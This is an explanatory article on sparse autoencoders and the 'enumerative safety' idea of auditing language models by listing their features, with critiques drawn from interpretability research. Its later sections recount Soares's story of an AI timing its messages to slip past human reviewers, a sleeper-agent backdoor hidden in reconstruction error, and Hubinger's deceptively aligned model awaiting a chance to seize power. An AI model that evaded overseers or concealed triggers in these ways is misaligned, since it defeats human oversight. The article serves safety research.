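# The safety case for sparse autoencoders: enumerative safety, deception detection and model auditing

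## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, to break that activity into a long list of units that people can inspect and often name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. It became prominent between late 2022 and 2024. Much of its appeal came from AI safety, where advocates hoped that a list of everything a model represents would help them rule out dangerous behaviour, detect deception from the model's internal activity and audit the model before release. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay primer published by Astral Codex Ten in September 2026, describes a field that was optimistic in 2023 and confused again by 2024 and 2025.

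### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. One can treat a list of 512 activations as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and researchers call the units of these layers neurons.

Neural networks are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated things. Knowing that such a neuron is active therefore tells us little about what the model is processing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The paper also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds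 to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The alternative unit is the feature, a property of the input or of the model's own state that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The idea has an older precedent in word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside language models. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as though gender were a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the general hypothesis as a weighted sum. If feature 1 has direction d₁ and is active with strength a₁, and so on for the others, the activation vector is

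x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

*Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that it has no satisfactory definition of "feature". Its working definition, which it calls slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Any plan to list all of a model's features is therefore vague about what counts as a feature.

### Superposition

A layer with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 features if their directions must all be at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not fully at right angles. This would explain polysemantic neurons, since most features would be spread across many neurons and each neuron would contribute to many features. The drawback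 is that features whose directions are not at right angles can interfere with one another.

Suppose three features, A, B and C, have directions of length 1 that lie 120 degrees apart. The dot product of a vector with one of these directions measures how far the vector extends along it, and the dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5. If only A is active, with strength 2, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are 2 for A, −1 for B and −1 for C. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, then recovers the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0.

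When A and B are both active with strength 1, A contributes 1 to its own reading and B subtracts 0.5, so A reads as 0.5. B reads as 0.5 for the same reason, and the ReLU sets C's reading of −1 to zero. The right features appear, but at half their true strength, a distortion called interference.

A worse ambiguity arises because the three directions in the same plane sum to zero. Strengths of 2, 0, 0 and strengths of 3, 1, 1 produce exactly the same activation vector, so no method could tell them apart from the vector alone. Only an assumption that few features are active at once favours 2, 0, 0. Researchers call this property sparsity, and superposition and attempts to undo it both depend on sparsity. Features that are rarely active together rarely interfere, so the network gains capacity with little drawback.

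Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this trade in small networks trained to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how far the result would carry over to real networks. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has since disputed that superposition explains the classic polysemantic neurons, in an essay that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything* (2026).

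Bricken and colleagues tried to build a model without superposition by forcing activations to be so sparse that neurons typically fired alone, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model predicts that one perfectly and guesses among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two unrelated situations, the model always guesses between two answers, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because training reduces loss, it favours the polysemantic neuron. The remaining option was to untangle a model's activations after training.

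### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, which it learns from a large collection of such vectors. Its units are called latents, and they usually outnumber the layer's dimensions. Papers often call latents "features" too, but a latent is part of the tool and may not match a feature that the model uses. The full set of latents and their directions is called the feature dictionary.

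The SAE treats each activation vector x in the same way:

1. The encoder subtracts a constant vector, multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per latent, and adds an offset for each latent. Each row yields a reading, much like the dot products in the plane.
2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. What remains are the latent activations f₁, f₂, … , most of which should be zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, adds up the results and restores the constant vector. This gives the reconstruction x̂.

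In symbols, with W_e and W_d for the encoder and decoder matrices and b_e and b_d for the offsets:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts these matrices and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible on average, while the language model itself stays fixed:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error between the activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them. The sum in brackets is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. The decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the directions. Training uses no labels, and no term in the loss measures whether the latents are meaningful.

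With λ at zero, the SAE can reconstruct well by using many latents at once, and the latents need not correspond to anything. Every latent stays off if λ is very high. In between, more sparsity means less accurate reconstruction, and the penalty also makes the latents' activations too low. A reader of the first SAE report gave the example of a single latent reconstructing the number 2 with λ equal to 1. The loss (2 − f)² + f is smallest at f = 1.5, so the trained latent's activation is 25% too low. More generally, a lone feature of strength a produces an activation of a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2.

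More powerful algorithms than the SAE exist for decomposing activations into sparse features. Bricken and colleagues tried several and chose the SAE, partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because it is weak. A stronger algorithm might find structure in the activations that the model's own layers could not use, since they are about as simple as an SAE.

### From toy data to a one-layer language model

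The first demonstration used artificial data. It appeared in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge that the AI company Conjecture published in December 2022. They generated fake activation vectors from 512 known directions in a 256-dimensional space. About five directions were active at a time, some were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained SAEs on these vectors and compared each true direction with the closest one learned. The SAEs recovered the directions almost completely for penalty weights from about 0.03 to 0.3, and for dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features.

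This somewhat surprised them, since the loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, not finding the true directions. When the sparsity penalty was too low, the SAE reconstructed the data well but recovered the true features badly, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the true features. They could draw no firm conclusion about a real language model with 31 million parameters, because its true features are unknown and the indirect signs of success looked very different from those in the toy data. Sharkey later attributed this to too little training, and regretted a tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, which many people had taken too seriously.

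Sharkey also supervised the next step, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), in which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

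They had thousands of latents to judge, so they used automated interpretation, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced earlier that year. A language model writes a label for each latent, and a score measures how well the label predicts when the latent is active. GPT-4 received five text fragments on which the latent was highly active, along with its activation on each token, and proposed an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to guess the activations on ten other fragments, five of them highly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true values. Every latent gets a label, but some labels are useless as predictors. For the first five latents in one dictionary, the scores ranged from −0.11, for the label "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a latent that responded to the number 5 and more weakly to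 personal names.

On average, the SAE latents scored far higher than the model's own axes, random directions or directions from two older statistical methods. Their lead was large in the early layers but nearly gone in the last. Scores fell considerably when the test used only random fragments, though the latents stayed ahead.

The reconstructions left out much of what the model used to make predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations of layer 2 in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Varying λ revealed no natural setting, because accuracy declined smoothly as sparsity increased. The researchers took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

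About three weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a deliberately simple model, a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and analysed one with 4,096 latents in detail. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in a similar way.

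That latent was hand-picked. For a fairer sample, one author scored latents and neurons at different levels of activation, without knowing which were which, on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that the scorer could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. The comparison excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they never or almost never fired.

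Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. This harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as setting the activations to zero did, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt" because they expected a long tail of rare features, with each further gain needing more latents than the last.

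They also checked whether the latents reflected the model or only the text. An SAE trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights produced many latents for single tokens and others they could not interpret, and they concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretation scores and other common quality measures are broadly similar for trained and random transformers, across model sizes and layers. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

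### Steering, linear probes and AUROC

A label describes when a latent is active, but not what the latent does. Researchers test this by steering, in which they strengthen or weaken a direction in the model's activations while it runs and observe how its behaviour changes. Bricken and colleagues gave their one-layer model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and held the Arabic-script latent at its highest observed value. For the latents they tested this way, the generated text matched the interpretation.

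Researchers who already know which property they want to detect can find a direction for it without an SAE by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples of a model's activations. In one basic version, they average the activations over many texts about cats, subtract the average over other texts, and use the result as a "cat" direction. The probe's score is the dot product of a new activation vector with that direction. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels and may find features that nobody thought to look for.

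Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. It scores the lie higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

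The figure does not depend on how common the true cases are, so it is convenient for comparing methods but easy to read too much into. For example, if one answer in a thousand is a lie, a detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers will produce alarms that are false about 98% of the time.

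## Enumerative safety: the argument from a complete list of features

Enumerative safety is the aim of ruling out dangerous behaviour by explaining a model through a complete list of its features. Researchers at Anthropic sketched the idea in September 2022, before anyone had a way to produce such a list, and it later became one of the main safety arguments for building SAEs.

### From *Toy Models* to a named goal

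Elhage and colleagues set out the idea in the strategy section of *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but found it unclear how anyone could show this. The most promising tool they could see was a way to identify every feature in the model, which would give them a universal quantifier ("for every feature in this model"). They thought this would be a significant step towards showing that certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out part of the model's computation) do not exist.

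They also hoped that a complete list would help with "unknown unknowns". Testers can only look for failures they have thought of, but someone who read through every feature might find a problem nobody had imagined.

Superposition makes it hard to list a model's features. If every neuron represented exactly one feature, a list of the neurons would be a list of the features. Conversely, anyone who knew all the feature directions could, with high probability, convert the model's activations into those of a larger model without superposition. Elhage and colleagues therefore counted any method that lists the features as a "solution to superposition". They saw three possible approaches: training models that have no superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combining the two. All three seemed feasible in toy models but very difficult in large language models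 that had to remain competitive.

SAEs find the directions after training, an approach for which the paper had already listed several drawbacks. Nobody would know how many features to look for. For a truly large model, the data might form a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need at least a thousand times as many entries as there are neurons. Training would also have fixed the amount of superposition, so the model would be under no pressure to become easier to decode.

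Elhage and colleagues qualified this argument in a footnote. A complete list of features would make it easy to say that a model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature, but they did not want to make that claim, because they expected any model that represents the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. A model that can summarise a crime novel, for instance, needs some representation of lying. They thought it might be possible to make a subtler claim, that no deceptive-behaviour feature takes part in certain circuits.

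In May 2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic, a co-author of *Toy Models*, returned to the idea in an informal essay. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning does not usually deal in claims of this kind. It measures averages over some distribution of inputs, while Olah was worried about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the training data. If M is the model, the contrast is roughly this:

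usual measurement: the share of test inputs x for which M(x) is a lie

desired claim: for every possible input x, M(x) is not a lie

Nobody can check the desired claim by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. A model might have millions or billions of features, which is still few enough to go through. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", and so cover all of the model's behaviour "in some sense". He thought the task might be slightly easier than the general claim implies, because perhaps only deliberate failures matter, but he had no clear idea how to define "deliberate" formally.

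Olah called the idea "vague, highly speculative" and said it depended on solving both superposition and the problem of scaling interpretability to large models. It was the "north star" of his team's research, but he thought there was a significant chance it would not work.

Both texts also explain why simpler methods might be inadequate. Elhage and colleagues warned that comparing a model's current activations with its activations on known examples of deception can be misleading, because superposition may cause unrelated features to point in partly similar directions. Olah gave the example of a linear probe for dogs in an image classifier. The probe may succeed in a layer that has no dog detector, because the layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog. The probe's accuracy would then give a false impression of what the layer represents.

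In August 2023, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described enumerative safety as the idea that one might list all the features in a model and check the list for those related to dangerous capabilities or intentions. A month later, Cunningham and colleagues called enumerative safety "an ambitious dream" in the conclusion of their SAE paper. They defined it as explaining a model's computations in human terms through a complete list of its features, and "thereby providing a guarantee" against dangerous behaviours such as deception. They hoped that their techniques were a step in that direction, but acknowledged that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in a layer.

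Later accounts of the idea sometimes omitted the footnote's qualification. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a report on policy and technology, describes an analysis that would show that a model is safe "because all of its component features are safe", or unsafe because some of them are harmful or have unknown behaviour. That is close to the claim that Elhage and colleagues had set aside.

### A guarantee or a screen

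Nanda and Cunningham and colleagues define enumerative safety differently. The strong form guarantees that a certain behaviour cannot occur. In the weak form, people look through the features for signs of trouble, including trouble that nobody thought to test for. This screening can still be useful when half the features are missing, although a gap that large would invalidate the guarantee.

Behavioural testing, in which people give a model many inputs and examine its outputs, can't provide the guarantee. If a model tells no lies on 10,000 randomly chosen test inputs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of lying is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to about 300,000 lies in a billion conversations. This limit applies only to conversations that resemble the test inputs, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

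The weak form competes more directly with behavioural testing. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie imagined researchers mapping a model's functions and finding that it could write code and hack. He asked whether this would differ from ordinary evaluations, which can already reveal that a model can hack. A screen is worth doing only if it finds things that ordinary tests miss, either because nobody thought of them or because the model hides them.

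Formal verification provides guarantees because engineers write a precise specification of what a program must do and then prove that the program meets it on every input. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, points out that people have done this for some complex human-written software. But nobody has a precise specification of "never lies". The strong form of enumerative safety would replace the specification with human-readable labels, and no proof checker can confirm that a label such as "intends to deceive" fits its feature. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss enumerative safety alongside formal verification and judge that verifying large, general systems is well beyond current interpretability.

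Olah had hoped for something in between. He thought that with enough effort people might break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about circuits small enough for the claims to become questions of mathematical reasoning. Each of these small claims, however, covers very little. More recent assessments tend to be less ambitious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats interpretability as one layer of defence among several, and describes the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as largely untested.

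### The five premises

Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Olah wrote the argument out step by step. To reach a guarantee, it needs at least these premises:

1. The model's computation breaks down into features, with nothing important left over.
2. The method finds all of them.
3. Each feature receives a correct label.
4. People can tell from the labelled features and their connections whether the model could behave dangerously.
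5. The list still holds on inputs unlike those that went into building it.

If all five premises are true, people can inspect the list of features and conclude that the model will not, for example, deceive its users on any input. This guarantee requires all five, but inspecting the list may still work as a screen if one is false.

One commenter on Segerie's essay sketched a view on which checking a random 95% of the features gives something like a 95% guarantee, depending on one's prior beliefs, but added that properly checking even one feature might be very hard. The figure also depends on how the danger is spread across features. If a single feature would reveal it, the chance of missing that feature is 5%. If an auditor would recognise the danger only by seeing ten features together, the chance that all ten are among those checked is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If any one of the ten would be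 enough, the chance of missing them all is close to zero. In practice, the features missing from a partial list are unlikely to be a random sample, because a dictionary has the least opportunity to learn the rarest ones.

The early critics also had doubts about the first three premises. Segerie complained that researchers still had no definition of a feature. An essay titled *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that weaker versions of the hypotheses behind premise 1 are probably true, but the strong versions are probably false. It adds that few researchers may hold the strong version outright, but the strategy of checking every feature implies some version of it.

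A full explanation of a large model would also be very long. In a comment on Segerie's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, even assuming that human concepts could make it up to a thousand times shorter than the model itself.

Olah had two answers to the problem of size. The first was that features come in families. In vision models, many features are variations of one another, such as the same curve at different angles, and the connections between them vary in the same regular way. Earlier work at Anthropic had found language-model neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. Such a family covering 1,000 tokens in 20 languages would contain 20,000 features, but one sentence would describe it. Olah compared this to a database,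 which people can understand without reading every entry. The second was that he expected many features to recur across models, so researchers would not have to start again each time.

Families of features would help a lot with screening. They help less with a guarantee, because someone still has to check that none of the 20,000 members is an exception, and an exception might be what an auditor is looking for.

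Olah's other answer was to have AI systems do the labelling, as Bills and colleagues had begun to do. He thought there was a significant chance that this would be very important, since interpretability might otherwise fail to keep pace with AI, but he preferred to do without it if possible. If people rely on one AI to audit another, they need a reason to trust the auditor, and he feared that many ways around this problem would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He also mentioned a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. This depends heavily on whether people can identify the important parts among 200,000 pages.

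Segerie found little encouragement in earlier work on vision models. Researchers had already built several tools that automatically labelled these models' neurons, but most neurons were hard to describe simply, and he saw no sign that the labels had changed how people made vision systems safer or more robust.

### Can people read danger from features?

Segerie's main objection was to premise 4, and it would apply even if the list were complete and correctly labelled. Suppose channel 127 in layer 53 of a model responds to guns. The model might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising a dangerous gun. Segerie concluded that features are not good or bad in themselves, and that asking which ones are dangerous is a badly posed question. He compared them to atoms, because knowing how dangerous each atom is does little to help predict the danger of what can be built from them.

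Later results from Anthropic fit this objection. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports features for dangerous and criminal content. The researchers found that some of these features contribute to the model's refusals of harmful requests, so deleting every feature with an alarming label could make a model less safe. They also caution that the existence of such features alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

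The *Toy Models* footnote had already given advocates of enumeration a reply, which was to study circuits as well as features. The connections between features should distinguish a gun feature that leads to a refusal from one that leads to instructions for building a gun. Cunningham and colleagues demonstrated on a small scale how one might trace these connections. They picked a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M that responds to text inside brackets and promotes a closing bracket as the next token. They collected 20 contexts in which this latent was at least half as active as its maximum, then removed the latents of the preceding layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal weakened it. Repeating this layer by layer produced a tree of causes, which they could label.

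This reply deals with the gun example in principle, but it makes the task much larger, because two layers with a million latents each have a trillion possible connections between them, though most may be negligible. The claim in the footnote covers every deceptive-behaviour feature, but only the circuits X, Y and Z. Someone has to specify those circuits first, which requires knowing what a dangerous circuit looks like, so the claim offers no guarantee against dangers that nobody has thought of.

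In 2024 nobody had got that far even with known dangers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers had found safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet but not the circuits that use them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* says that a truly satisfactory analysis would probably require finding those circuits.

Segerie interpreted Olah's proposal as enumerative safety restated in terms of circuits, and he did not think the restatement solved its problems. In his view, the properties that make a model dangerous are high-level abilities, such as hacking, flattering users or situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Situational awareness probably draws on many ordinary features, such as the date, the model's location and what its users need. None of these looks alarming, and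 a model without them would be less useful. Some of what produces a dangerous ability may also be outside the model. Segerie borrowed the example of a system that follows a recipe book. A complete description of the network would include how it follows the book, but not the recipes.

He also cited Deep Deceptiveness, an argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that an AI can deceive people even if none of its parts is deceptive. Soares was arguing against the plan of training AIs not to think deceptive thoughts. He illustrated the problem with a story he called unlikely and overly specific.

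In the story, an AI is designing an artificial bacterium and sends instructions to a laboratory that people run. It has been trained to break off any thought about deceiving them. It notices that long instructions cause long delays. The delays happen because people stop to review the instructions, but the AI can't think about avoiding review without triggering the block. So its general routine for stuck problems translates the situation into an abstract graph, a format it also uses for strategy games and network routing. Some numbers in the graph represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's messages. A search through the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday, send a dozen or so short requests, and then send the long one. The AI has evaded its overseers using only general problem-solving habits, and training those habits away would make it far less capable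 at ordinary work.

A list of this AI's features would include graph search, scheduling and some facts about the staff. Someone who could follow the circuits might notice that estimates of the operators' attention were influencing when the AI sent its messages. Soares did not think this kind of detection was impossible, but he thought it would take a deep understanding of how the AI combines its habits of thought. That requires much more than a labelled list, and the AI may combine those habits in new ways each time.

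*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* treats Segerie's point about high-level abilities as a reason for hope. It concedes that full enumeration is probably too hard and would take too many resources, but argues that safety may not need it. An engineer can judge whether a bridge is stable without knowing how its steel crystals vibrate, because the small-scale details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. If neural networks separate into levels similarly, deception would belong to a high level, where perhaps only a couple of behaviours are active on each token. Checking every token for deception might then take few resources. The essay presents this story as plausible but does not rate it as more than 50% likely. This is also a different safety argument, because it depends on finding the right level to monitor instead of on a complete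 list of features.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Segerie was asking the wrong question. In a comment on the essay, he argued that one can't judge new science by demanding to know its applications in advance, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. This is a reasonable defence of interpretability research, but it doesn't make premise 4 more likely to be true. Ngo also thought people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

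### Inputs unlike the training text

Premise 5 matters because a model may become dangerous in a situation unlike any in the data. Elhage and colleagues noticed that features that tend to occur together often have directions at right angles to one another. This suggested that researchers could study a model on one narrow kind of text at a time, where there is little interference. They doubted this would be enough, because safety claims have to hold for all kinds of text, including kinds the model has never encountered.

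A related limitation is that an SAE's loss depends only on the sample of activations it is trained on. In a later review of his own critique, Segerie gave an example that he credited to Fabien Roger. It involves a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor that makes it behave normally until a certain trigger appears in the input. Segerie predicted that if an SAE were trained on this model's activations using only text without the trigger, no deception feature would appear in the dictionary. This was a thought experiment, and he suggested that somebody try it.

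A three-dimensional example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the activations vary only in the first two dimensions on all the SAE's training text, and the SAE learns one latent for each, A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0). The trigger activates a further feature, T = (0, 0, 1). On an ordinary input where only A is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0, 0). If the trigger adds T with strength 3, the vector becomes (1, 0, 3). An ideal SAE trained on the ordinary text would still activate only A, with strength 1, and reconstruct (1, 0, 0). The backdoor's entire contribution would be in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild.

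The result may be more confusing if T is not at right angles to the other directions. Let T be (0.6, 0, 0.8), again with strength 3. The activation vector is now (2.8, 0, 2.4), and the dictionary reports A with strength 2.8. If A were labelled "polite requests", a person reading the list would think the request was unusually polite.

A large reconstruction error could serve as a warning that something unfamiliar is happening. The warning would come only once the trigger had appeared, so it might help people who monitor a model in use but would not support a guarantee before release. A method that worked from the model's weights, rather than from activations as an SAE does, might find the backdoor, because it leaves traces in the weights whether or not the trigger is present.

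Segerie acknowledged that his example might be a bit unfair, since the data used to create a sleeper agent contains deceptive behaviour. An auditor who had that data could include it when training the SAE. He thought that leaving it out was perhaps closer to the case of a model that becomes deceptive on its own, where no such data would exist. The model might represent its own deception with a direction it already uses for deceit in stories. The dictionary would then contain the feature, but probably with a label about fiction.

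In a passage Segerie quoted in the original essay, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had described the harder case of a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well because doing so serves some other goal of its own. Hubinger argued that such a model need not be planning any deception, just as a factory cleaning robot need not have a plan for what to do if it ended up in a jungle. The model might have learned that doing what its overseers want is a good way to gain influence, and start thinking about seizing power only when an opportunity arose. Until then, even a perfect list of its features and circuits would contain no such plan.

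## Whether a feature dictionary can be complete and stable

No one has yet produced a perfect list of a model's features. Since 2024, researchers have studied how much of a model real dictionaries capture, whether a second training run produces the same list, and how much we can conclude from a good label. Their results test the first three premises of enumerative safety: that a model's computation breaks down into features, that the method finds all of them, and that each gets a correct label.

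### How much a dictionary captures

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, May 2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active per token on average. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which means their squared error was at most 35% of the error from always guessing the average activation vector. Latents that never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens were considered dead. These made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which therefore had only about 12 million working latents.

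The researchers also looked for particular concepts, because the share of variance explained does not show which ones are missing. They gave Sonnet a short prompt that named a concept, such as the physicist Richard Feynman, and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label was specific to the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

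Concepts that appeared more often in text were much more likely to have a latent. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For 12 million working latents, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents, and the training data would probably have to grow in proportion. This is a problem for both screening and guarantees, because the representations that most worry an auditor may be rare in ordinary text.

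A dictionary can retain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The reconstruction could then be accurate even though the dictionary has no entry for the city. An auditor would likewise find no entry for a dangerous concept that the dictionary represents only as a combination of harmless ones.

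Anthropic's researchers had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, but thought the total was quite likely orders of magnitude larger than the number they had found. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a comparable dictionary, an SAE with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). They replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. They also reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. But when they substituted the SAE's reconstructions for GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

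The same GPT-4 SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure from Bricken and colleagues, which compares the harm done by the reconstructions with the harm done by setting the activations to zero. The two figures are compatible because setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 when its activations are set to zero. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of the difference gives a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is tiny compared with 10, but a developer might have to multiply the training compute several times over to reduce the loss by that much.

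OpenAI's researchers thought much larger dictionaries might be necessary. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, OpenAI's summary of the work for a general audience, estimates that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

### What larger dictionaries leave out

If the missing part of the activations consisted only of rare features, larger dictionaries would eventually capture it. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell smoothly as their dictionaries grew, but their fitted curve matched the data much better when it included a constant error that no increase in size would remove. They suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

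Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder directly. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open models from Google and Meta, and computed the SAEs' error on each one. They then looked for a single matrix B that would predict the error from the original activation vector x. This splits the error into two parts:

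x − x̂ = Bx + n

Here Bx is the part of the error that a linear function of the activations can predict, and n, the nonlinear error, is everything else. The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. It shrank as dictionaries grew, which would be expected if it contained features that smaller dictionaries had not learned.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error, n, stayed about the same size across dictionaries that differed in size by orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active latents per token was similar. In other layers, it shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew. It also seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one dictionary, the SAE for n left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear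 part, and its latents were slightly harder to label. A more powerful encoder improved overall reconstruction but hardly changed n.

Adding the nonlinear error back to the reconstructions improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size, so an auditor can't safely ignore it as noise. However, the error doesn't prove that models use features that no list of directions could represent, because the SAE's own mistakes may produce some of it. If the trend in the middle layers continues, the result casts doubt on whether adding latents can make premise 2 true. It is weaker evidence against premise 1.

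### The cost of reading the list

At 30 seconds per latent, one person would need about 283,000 hours, or roughly 140 working years, to review all 34 million latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary. Leaving out the dead latents reduces this to 100,000 hours, or 50 working years, which 1,000 people could complete in two and a half weeks. A company that considered the result a reliable safety check could afford the review.

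A complete list might need a much larger dictionary. The same 1,000 people would take about four years to review a billion working latents, and about 4,000 years to review a trillion. Thirty seconds per latent is only enough time to read a label and a few examples, not to check whether the label is right.

Anthropic's researchers searched the Sonnet dictionaries mainly with targeted prompts, looking at which latents became active on text about a topic of interest. They did not attempt an exhaustive inspection. Targeted prompts are a sensible way to find a known concept, but researchers can't write one for a danger they have not thought of, so the method loses the advantage that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for from a complete list.

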